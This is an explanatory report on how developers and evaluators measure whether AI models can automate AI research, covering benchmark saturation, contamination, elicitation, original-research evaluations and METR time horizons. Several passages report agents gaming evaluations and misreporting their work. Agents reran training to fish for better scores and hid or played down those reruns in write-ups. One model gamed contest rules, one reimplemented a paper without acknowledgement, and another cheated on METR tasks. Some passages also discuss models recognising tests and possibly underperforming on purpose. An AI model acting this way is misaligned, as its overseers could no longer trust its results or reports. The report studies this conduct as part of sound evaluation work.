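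Chaining tasks is also much harder than doing them separately. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and nobody repairs its mistakes, it will complete 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete all 20 steps 82% of the time. A model that improved this much would go from usually failing at the whole project to usually finishing it, but its score on a suite of separate tasks would rise from 90% to 99%, which looks like a small improvement.

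Google DeepMind has since released Gemini 4 Argon. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, its model card lists both the automation and acceleration levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31% chance that the company will report before the end of 2027 that a model has reached either level.

### Anthropic's training-code task

*When AI builds itself* describes a similar speed test that Anthropic runs every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it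 4 times as fast.

Claude's best result is 13 times faster than the human one, but much of the practical saving comes early. If the original code takes 52 minutes, the researcher's version takes 13, a saving of 75%, and Claude's takes 1, a saving of 98%. The speed-up also depends on the starting code. If Anthropic had begun with code twice as fast, the same final program would count as a 26-fold speed-up. The human estimate also covers a day's work at most, and someone with a month might get well beyond a 4-fold speed-up.

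Anthropic concludes only that Claude is now superhuman at "optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment", which is one part of research. It says Claude is still far behind people at judging which goals to pursue. The 52-fold speedup therefore doesn't measure how much faster Claude does research. A laboratory also couldn't expect Claude to make the training of its next large model 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already removed the obvious waste from that code.

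The training-code task doesn't test that judgement, because someone else has fixed the goal and the measure of success, and Claude finds out whether a change helped as soon as the code has run. Real research seldom has such clear goals or such quick feedback. Tests of original research, in which a model has to come up with its own ideas, cover more of this work but are harder to score.

Clear scores and quick feedback may also make a task easier for a model to learn. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which is simplest when a program can grade thousands of them. Models may therefore improve faster at the kind of work in the suites than at other research work. If so, rising scores overstate how quickly models are becoming able to do a researcher's whole job.

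The task was more useful for threshold decisions when scores were low. A 3-fold speed-up leaves some doubt about whether a model can match a few hours of skilled work. A model that reaches a 52-fold speed-up clearly can on this task, so the result can no longer help show that the model is far from the threshold. Anthropic had already relied on its staff survey when it judged Claude Opus 4.6.

### What saturation does to a rule-out test

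The training-code task has no obvious maximum score, so it can still show which of two models writes faster code. Suites that measure the percentage of tasks solved eventually lose this ability. One example is SWE-bench, in which a model receives a real bug report and has to fix the software so that it passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' SWE-bench scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years.

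Google DeepMind published a comparison in February 2026 in which four models from three companies looked about equally capable on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, with scores between 79.6% and 80.8%. The same four models ranged from 54.0% to 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works through a computer's command line.

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic calls reproducing research a prerequisite for doing original research, so a model that fails probably can't do a researcher's job. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But passing doesn't show that a model can automate research, because the test uses experiments that people have already chosen and coded. A model can be excellent at reproducing these experiments without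 being able to choose or design its own.

When a suite saturates, a pass becomes much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can do a researcher's whole job, and is sure that any model with that ability would pass. If only 20% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the tester's estimate from 10% to 36%. If 95% of models without the ability pass a few years later, a pass raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. Failure would still rule the ability out, but almost no new model would fail.

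A developer in this position needs either a harder suite or another kind of evidence. Harder versions of existing suites can make the differences between models visible again for a time. Google DeepMind reported in August 2026 that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 14.9% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Its predecessor had scored 78.0% and 5.4%, so the success rate on the harder tasks in version 3.0 had almost tripled.

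OpenAI has built two suites that test larger pieces of AI research than fixing a bug. In MLE-bench, an agent attempts past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset, and the testers compare its results with those of the human entrants. In PaperBench, an agent has to rebuild the experiments of recent AI papers without the original code. PaperBench requires much more than CORE-Bench, which supplies the code, but in both the research idea comes from someone else.

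Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests are a good example of replacing a suite before it becomes useless. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so the company could still argue that the model was below the critical level. For AI research, the February model card reports no comparable harder suite, only that the RE-Bench average remained below an unstated threshold.

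Tasks for harder suites take longer to design, and comparing models with human experts becomes expensive if each attempt lasts a week instead of a day. Models went from 20% on CORE-Bench to saturation in fifteen months, which suggests that a developer may have little time before it needs a new suite.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Even an unsaturated suite can give a misleading score. A score that is too high may cause a false alarm, while one that is too low may lead the developer to miss a threshold crossing.

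If a suite's tasks and solutions are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data. This contamination raises scores because the model can repeat a solution instead of working one out, and a developer can't easily tell how much of an improvement comes from greater ability and how much from having seen the tasks. Keeping the tasks private helps. AutomationBench, one of the suites in Google DeepMind's August comparison, uses a private set.

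Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the tester intended, also usually raises scores. In a training-code task, an agent might make the program faster by skipping part of the training, so Anthropic requires the code to pass correctness checks. But a tester who discards every suspicious success may underestimate the model. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in 2 of the 11 challenges it solved. Experts who read the records of those attempts judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Google DeepMind cautiously counted both as solved.

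Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability, lowers scores. The software around a model can make a large difference because it determines which tools the model can use and how it keeps track of its work. Google DeepMind lists two sets of Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, one with all models using the same software and one with the best results that developers reported using other software. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% with the common software and 77.3% with OpenAI's own. GPT-5.2 rose from 54.0% to 62.2%. If a developer had set an alert threshold at 70%, GPT-5.3-Codex would have crossed it with OpenAI's software but not with the common software.

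The RE-Bench result for Gemini 3 Pro may understate the model's ability. Google DeepMind used the agent software from METR's original study with few changes, which made its results easier to compare with METR's. But METR wrote that software for models a year older, and a newer model might do better with tools designed for it. For a safety decision, a developer should try to find the highest score a model can achieve, even if this makes comparisons with earlier models less exact.

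A model might also deliberately hold back if it recognises a test. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash can tell when it is in a testing environment but can't get around the restrictions there. The company monitors the combination of these two skills using one of its tracked capability levels. These levels, introduced in April 2026 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*, are meant to capture significant risks at lower levels of ability than the critical ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. Such reasoning doesn't prove that a model has underperformed, but it gives testers a reason to read the records of failed attempts as carefully as those of successful ones.

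### Cost, repetition and early warning

Defenders of test suites can accept these criticisms and still argue that developers should run the suites, because they take little time compared with any study of people at work. Google DeepMind's 24 two-hour runs on each of five RE-Bench tasks amount to at most 240 hours of agent time for one model. An engineer would need six 40-hour weeks to work that long, but agents running in parallel could finish in an afternoon.

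Developers can also repeat the same tasks for every model. Staff surveys are harder to compare over time because the staff, their projects and their expectations change between models. Anthropic's training-code task stays the same, so the company can attribute a higher score to the new model and the software around it rather than to a change in its researchers' enthusiasm.

Suites can also provide results before anyone has used a model for real work. Google DeepMind runs automated tests on candidate versions of a model when a training run ends, and uses the results to decide whether a fuller assessment is needed. A productivity study can begin only after researchers have had time to learn what the model does well, and by then the model may already be helping to build its successor.

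A suite's results are useful even if they can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the speed-up in Anthropic's training-code task grew about 17-fold. This didn't show that Claude could replace a researcher, but it gave the company good reason to start slower, more expensive investigations early enough to affect a decision.

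## Tests of original research

A model that scores well on tasks with a fixed goal may still be unable to produce a research result that others would consider new. A few recent evaluations test whether models can do this. Agents have mostly failed them, and careless experiments and poor judgement explain the failures at least as well as a lack of ideas does.

### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The agent has to do the whole project: think of an idea, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and try again. It has never seen the human paper and has no internet access.

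The human technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which improves on a common way of training models to write code. Normally, the model attempts a problem, a program tests the attempt, and the model gets a reward if the tests pass. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the weakness of this method is that the model learns from a single number per attempt. If a long program fails, that number doesn't show which part was wrong, although the computer often produces an error message that does.

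SDPO uses the message. Suppose a program crashes because line 12 reads past the end of a list. The training software shows the model its own attempt together with the error message, and records the probability the model now assigns to each word of the attempt. The faulty words on line 12 become less probable, while most of the others hardly change. The software then trains the model to produce those same probabilities without seeing the message. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, a paper that builds on SDPO, calls the model that has read the feedback a "self-teacher".

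Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, about what eight GPUs provide in two weeks. Each agent had to invent a post-training technique (a way of training a model further after it has learned from large amounts of text) that beat a strong existing baseline. Owen and Bye measured each technique's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 53.5 would achieve 35% of SDPO's gain.

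On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and a laboratory with time to spare could also have trained for longer with the old technique. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

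Both agents nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. This can look like a real gain even when nothing has improved. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. The agents' working notes show that both recognised this problem but went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both agents also described their techniques at length without acknowledging how little effect the techniques had or how much they owed to existing work.

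Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whichever it was, a laboratory would have to check every result. Real improvements can also be mixed in with the false ones. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable cut the best time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a new technique, but it also gamed the rules, so people had to regrade much of its solution.

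### What one target paper can show

A single success on InnovationEval would prove that a model can produce an innovation of this quality at least once. A single failure would prove much less, because a model that could match one in five such papers would fail a one-paper test 80% of the time.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage because SDPO is a published success. Many research teams spend 3,000 GPU-hours on an idea that doesn't work, and they seldom publish the result. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline and budget and count how many came close to SDPO.

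Anthropic compared its agents with a human result that was much easier to beat, and the agents far exceeded it. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Scores ranged from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on correct answers). Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so agents can do original work on a problem with a clear score, despite their results on InnovationEval. They may have beaten the researchers partly because a week of tuning existing methods is easier to beat than a good paper.

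The SDPO test also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had probably been trained on the paper, and it got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of that score to memory. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) could have the same problem. It removed the proposed methods from five published papers and had agents try to beat strong human baselines. Using five papers makes the result depend less on luck, but later models may have been trained on all five.

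Contamination did at least let Owen and Bye separate having an idea from making it work. Claude Fable 5.1, which also showed signs of having memorised the paper, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 had the paper's full text. None of these models matched the original score, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the failures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the limits affected the version that Owen and Bye used, its failure is poor evidence about what Anthropic's staff can do with an unrestricted model.

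### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no single score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The answers weren't online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary conference reviewers would have been less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

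Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two research questions, along with $3,000 for its own running costs, separate credit for chips, and full internet access. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections. Their main reasons were:

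- **Badly chosen data and experiments.** The agents relied on small sets of hand-picked or artificial examples. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the choices in the personas paper "bizarre, and hard to understand".
- **Conclusions that didn't follow.** The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap".
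- **Little that was new.** Nguyen saw no original positive contribution in the detector paper, which largely repeated earlier work.
- **Unclear writing.** The papers were dense and full of qualifications, and it was hard to tell which findings mattered.

Apart from one bug in the agent software that the team had to fix, the agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good and resembled the human authors' early approaches.

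The agents struggled once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

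The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the AI reviewer had no such stake and made many of the same criticisms. A second attempt at the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in most of the same ways, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

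Sol was less honest in InnovationEval, where it concealed its reruns, than in the evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. This may be because InnovationEval asked it to raise a score, while a reviewer in the other evaluation could accept a well-supported negative result. If so, laboratories may need to check agents' work most carefully on the problems that are easiest to score.

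### Choosing the next step

Kirgis and colleagues consider poor judgement a main cause of failure, though some co-authors attribute the same behaviour to faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon a belief. Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement on a smaller scale by testing whether a model can choose a better next step than a researcher did.

Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the session. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of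 the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The selection strongly favours the models, because it includes only cases where the researcher is known to have chosen badly. Even so, Mythos Preview failed to beat the researcher in 36% of them. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran a check on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won about 20% of the time.

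The two results show how much the win rate depends on which decisions are selected. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time elsewhere. If one decision in five is a detour, it wins about 29% of all decisions. It would win half of them only if 68% were detours.

The judging is also uneven because the judge could see how the researcher's choice turned out, while nobody carried out the model's proposal. This helps the model when the researcher's choice led to a detour, even though the model's proposal might have led to a worse one. It helps the researcher at strong moments, when the researcher's choice visibly worked. A judge that just favoured whatever hadn't failed could therefore produce both results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by following both options to the end and grading both outcomes.

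The comparison between models is more useful, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. The 13-point rise over five months is probably real, although each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points. It shows that models are getting better at spotting a way around certain mistakes, which could help a researcher who asks for a second opinion.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the consequences of a series of choices. In each of its eight private tasks, the model or human expert being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, identical for all participants, does the programming. The score depends on how much computing time a participant needs to reach a given result. A model with a multiplier of 2 matches the best human attempt in half the time on the same chip.

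Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. It did considerably better than Opus 4.8 did in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, partly because it is a newer model and partly because these tasks are more clearly defined, with a fixed problem and quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also noticed that the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

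### Whether failure rules out a threshold

A low score on InnovationEval can't rule out that a model meets the entry-level researcher threshold that Anthropic used until February 2026, because junior researchers seldom invent a training method as good as SDPO, and their employers don't expect them to. Even experienced researchers mostly adapt existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. It classified none of them, and none of the human experts' submissions, as having a component that was new to the literature. It classified 72% of the experts' submissions as new combinations of known methods.

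The reasons for the rejections in the shadow evaluations are more relevant to whether an agent could do a junior job than the rejections themselves. A junior researcher who ignored page limits, stopped exploring after five hours and left half the budget unspent would need a lot of supervision. But the agents had no supervisor to correct them on the first day, and most juniors do. A better test for this threshold would give an agent the guidance a new employee gets and measure how much of a senior colleague's time it used.

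Failure is stronger evidence that a model doesn't meet Anthropic's current substitution test, which requires that its models be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers. Some of those people invent methods and choose which problems to work on, so a model that repeatedly failed to match good papers, across many topics and with a fair budget, couldn't replace them all. One paper on post-training and two shadow evaluations are too few to establish such repeated failure, and the models they tested are no longer the newest.

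The acceleration test doesn't require AI to have any ideas. People could supply the ideas while agents build and test them faster. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that agents could also speed up progress by choosing better experiments, which would get more from the same chips. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system bigger, find out what breaks and fix it, work that Claude does well.

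*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by members of the Kirgis team, takes the opposite view. It accepts that agents can speed up narrow, checkable work such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest part of research would limit the overall pace. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know whether open-ended research is such a bottleneck.

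The disagreement is largely about how much of the work agents can't speed up. Speeding up half of it can at most double researchers' output, but making 90% of it a hundred times faster would raise output about ninefold. In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual to double overall progress without extra chips. If algorithmic progress rises in proportion to researchers' output, agents that can't do original research could still make that doubling possible, unless such research made up more than about a third of the work. Counting hours could understate this share, since Owen's interviewees thought that planning mattered far more than the time spent on it would suggest.

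## Time horizons

Each test described so far has its own scale, so a RE-Bench average of 1.27 can't be compared directly with 15% of SDPO's gain. Neither figure shows how close a model is to doing someone's job. METR's time horizon measures tasks in a unit employers already understand, the hours a skilled person would need to do them. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person five hours. A horizon of a month or a year therefore seems like it should match some kind of employee, and forecasters have tried to work out which kind.

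### From timed tasks to one number

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, almost all of them in software, and times skilled people doing each one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed this measure because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. METR therefore combined RE-Bench with a set of 66 single steps from a software developer's work, which take between 1 and 30 seconds, and HCAST, a collection of tasks that take from minutes to more than a day.

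*The latest AI scaling graph*, an otherwise critical essay, describes one of the long tasks, in which the agent has to write software that matches incoming payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The task's specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average to complete it.

A model then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. In the notation of *How to game the METR plot*, slightly expanded, the curve is:

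p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *p* is the model's chance of success. METR fits *h* and β to the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly *p* falls each time *t* doubles. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizons on the original suite as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings. The odds of success are four to one at 80% and even at 50%, so their natural logarithms are 1.39 and 0. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.4 per doubling, which means that each time the task doubles in length, the odds that Opus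 4.5 succeeds fall by about a third.

Because the slope is gentle, Opus 4.5 would, on this curve, still complete 22% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, but it would also fail some very short ones. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to one, which the curve reaches at about 2 minutes, 7.3 doublings below 289 minutes.

### Why the 95% figure is unsafe

The estimate that a model needs checking on anything longer than 2 minutes is weak evidence that it couldn't replace an employee. METR's data include little information about success rates high enough to make checking unnecessary, and the 2-minute figure comes mostly from the assumption that the curve is logistic. A small change in the middle of the curve moves the far end a long way.

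METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of time-horizon forecasts, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. The table extends both models' curves and treats Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours.

| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 16 hours |
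| 80% | 27 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |

The newer model's 50% horizon is a little over three times as long as the older model's, while its 95% horizon is about 27 times as long. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, which may explain part of the difference. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon were 32 hours and its 80% horizon were still 4 hours, the model would be better at long tasks, but the curve would be flatter and its 95% horizon would fall from 50 minutes to 23.

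Faulty tasks also distort the measurement. If 3% of the short tasks have a broken scoring program or an ambiguous instruction, even a perfect worker fails 3% of them, and the curve comes out flatter than it should. This hardly affects the time horizon at 50% success, but it makes the time horizon at 99% meaningless.

The 2-minute figure also can't be read as a 5% chance that Opus 4.5 makes a fatal mistake in each 2-minute step of a longer task. A 289-minute task contains about 145 such steps, so if those chances were independent, the model would finish fewer than one in a thousand of these tasks. It finishes half, so either it repairs most of its mistakes or its failures cluster in certain kinds of task that it nearly always gets wrong.

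A 50% success rate could describe a model that reliably does half its assignments and never manages the other half, or one that might fail at any of them. The curve is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to an employer, because a manager can learn which assignments to give the first model, while somebody has to check all of the second model's work. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5 had the highest 50% horizon METR had recorded, but that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The 80% figure was probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace a junior employee, since junior employees mostly get assignments that the employer expects to succeed.

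### The trend

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with a larger suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 196 days (about six and a half months) over the whole period. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some older models were no longer available.

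Progress among recent models looks faster. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculates that the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, roughly a tenfold increase per year. The post raises the possibility that METR's focus on coding, where developers concentrate their efforts, might explain this, and checks the result against Epoch AI's capabilities index. That index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but developers train their models to do well on the kinds of test that make up both measures, so both could be distorted in the same way.

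*How to game the METR plot* makes the more fundamental objection that exponential growth "pops out almost tautologically" from METR's methods. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one additional long task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend, and METR mostly tests models that it expects to advance the frontier.

This is partly right, but the cause is more the spacing of METR's tasks than the logistic curve. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length. If a suite had ten tasks of 1 hour, ten of 2 hours, ten of 4 hours and so on, and each new generation of models solved ten more tasks than the last, the score would rise in a straight line while the horizon doubled every generation. Whether this counts as steady or explosive progress depends on whether the step from 1 hour to 2 is as large as the step from 50 hours to 100, and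 the data can't settle that. Even with this spacing, the trend could have slowed, but so far it hasn't.

The trend is also visible only over years. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. A developer making a decision about one model needs a much more precise measurement than someone plotting six years of progress.

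### Running out of long tasks

The January revision raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With a slope of 0.4, the horizon doubles when success on tasks near it rises by only 10 percentage points, or about three more tasks solved out of 31.

The results soon became very imprecise. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR called the measurement extremely noisy. At 5 hours, Opus 4.6 would be barely better than Opus 4.5. At 66 hours, it would have a good chance of completing a project that takes a person a week and a half. Claude Mythos Preview, released a few months later, reached the upper edge of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust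 it*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

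For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. Four succeed honestly, two succeed by cheating and four fail. The model's success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those two attempts, and 60% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.4, going from 40% to 60% makes the horizon four times as long. The highest estimate for Sol is over 24 times the lowest, so cheating was probably common on the tasks that most affected the estimate, or the curve was even flatter than in this example.

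Which figure to use depends on the decision. An employer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, because work that only looks finished is no use to them. A tester trying to rule out a dangerous capability should be cautious and use one of the higher estimates. Google DeepMind was similarly cautious when it counted Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts as successes. Sol looks no better than Opus 4.6 on the lowest estimate, but could do nearly seven weeks' work on the highest.

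The obvious remedy is longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* calls for tasks of between 16 hours and 5 days, and asks why METR had added so few. Cost must be part of the reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000. If two people attempt each of 30 week-long tasks at $150 an hour, their time alone costs $360,000. For month-long tasks it costs about $1.5 million, and developers may release a new model while those people are still working.

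In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that the team could build software tasks long enough to measure models' true horizons through the end of 2026. She argued that agents had already produced a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, each of which would take people weeks or months. The projects were unusually well specified and the results were imperfect, but they were better than a horizon of a few hours would suggest. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

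METR's choice of agent software may also have kept its estimates low. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding products their developers build around them, even though much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from those products. METR generally uses its own or other general-purpose software, which makes models easier to compare but, as with Google DeepMind's RE-Bench runs, may not show the most they can do.

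### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues tried to address these limits in METR's update of 20 November, which tested public models on abilities relevant to AI R&D. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

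The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but their lengths are less certain. METR timed people on most of the original tasks. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how long a project would take when nobody has completed it, and people who plan software projects are known to be bad at this. If METR overestimated the lengths of the long tasks by a factor of two, the horizons that depend on them would be twice as long as they should be. At recent rates of progress, that would make a model look about four months more advanced than it is.

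The update found that progress was still exponential on work that a program can check. Models were weaker on work that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing evaluations is a fair test of a research job, because METR pays its own researchers to do it. A good evaluation, much like a good experiment, has to measure something that matters, resist cheating, and be neither too easy nor impossible. Scoring philosophical arguments is further from a lab's daily work, but it requires telling a strong argument from a weak one without an answer key. Research requires this too, and the agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues drew conclusions that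 their own experiments didn't support.

The evaluation-design result would be more informative with a human comparison. METR's researchers presumably reject many of their own ideas for tests, and a new hire's first ten proposals might not include a useful one either. Grading the designs is also more subjective than checking whether code passes a software test. Still, a model that could take over the work of evaluation researchers would probably have produced at least one useful design. The result also suggests that METR can't yet rely on models to fix its shortage of tests.

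Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on them and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Kinniment and colleagues also modelled an index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons. Indices are useful when tasks are hard to time. Epoch AI's index, for instance, combines scores from many benchmarks, so it can rank models without data on how long each question would take a person. But a rise of ten index points has no obvious meaning to an employer, so people tend to convert it back into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the usual rule of thumb, that a rise of about five points on Epoch AI's index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, similarly converted scores on Anthropic's internal index and estimated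 that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate assumes that the relationship still holds for tasks longer than those on which METR could check it.

METR will probably keep having trouble measuring these capabilities. Automatic scoring makes a task both easy to train on and cheap to use in a test, so models tend to master the cheap tests first. Evaluators are left with long projects that are expensive to time and open-ended ones on which experts have to grade every answer.

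### What horizon would equal a junior researcher

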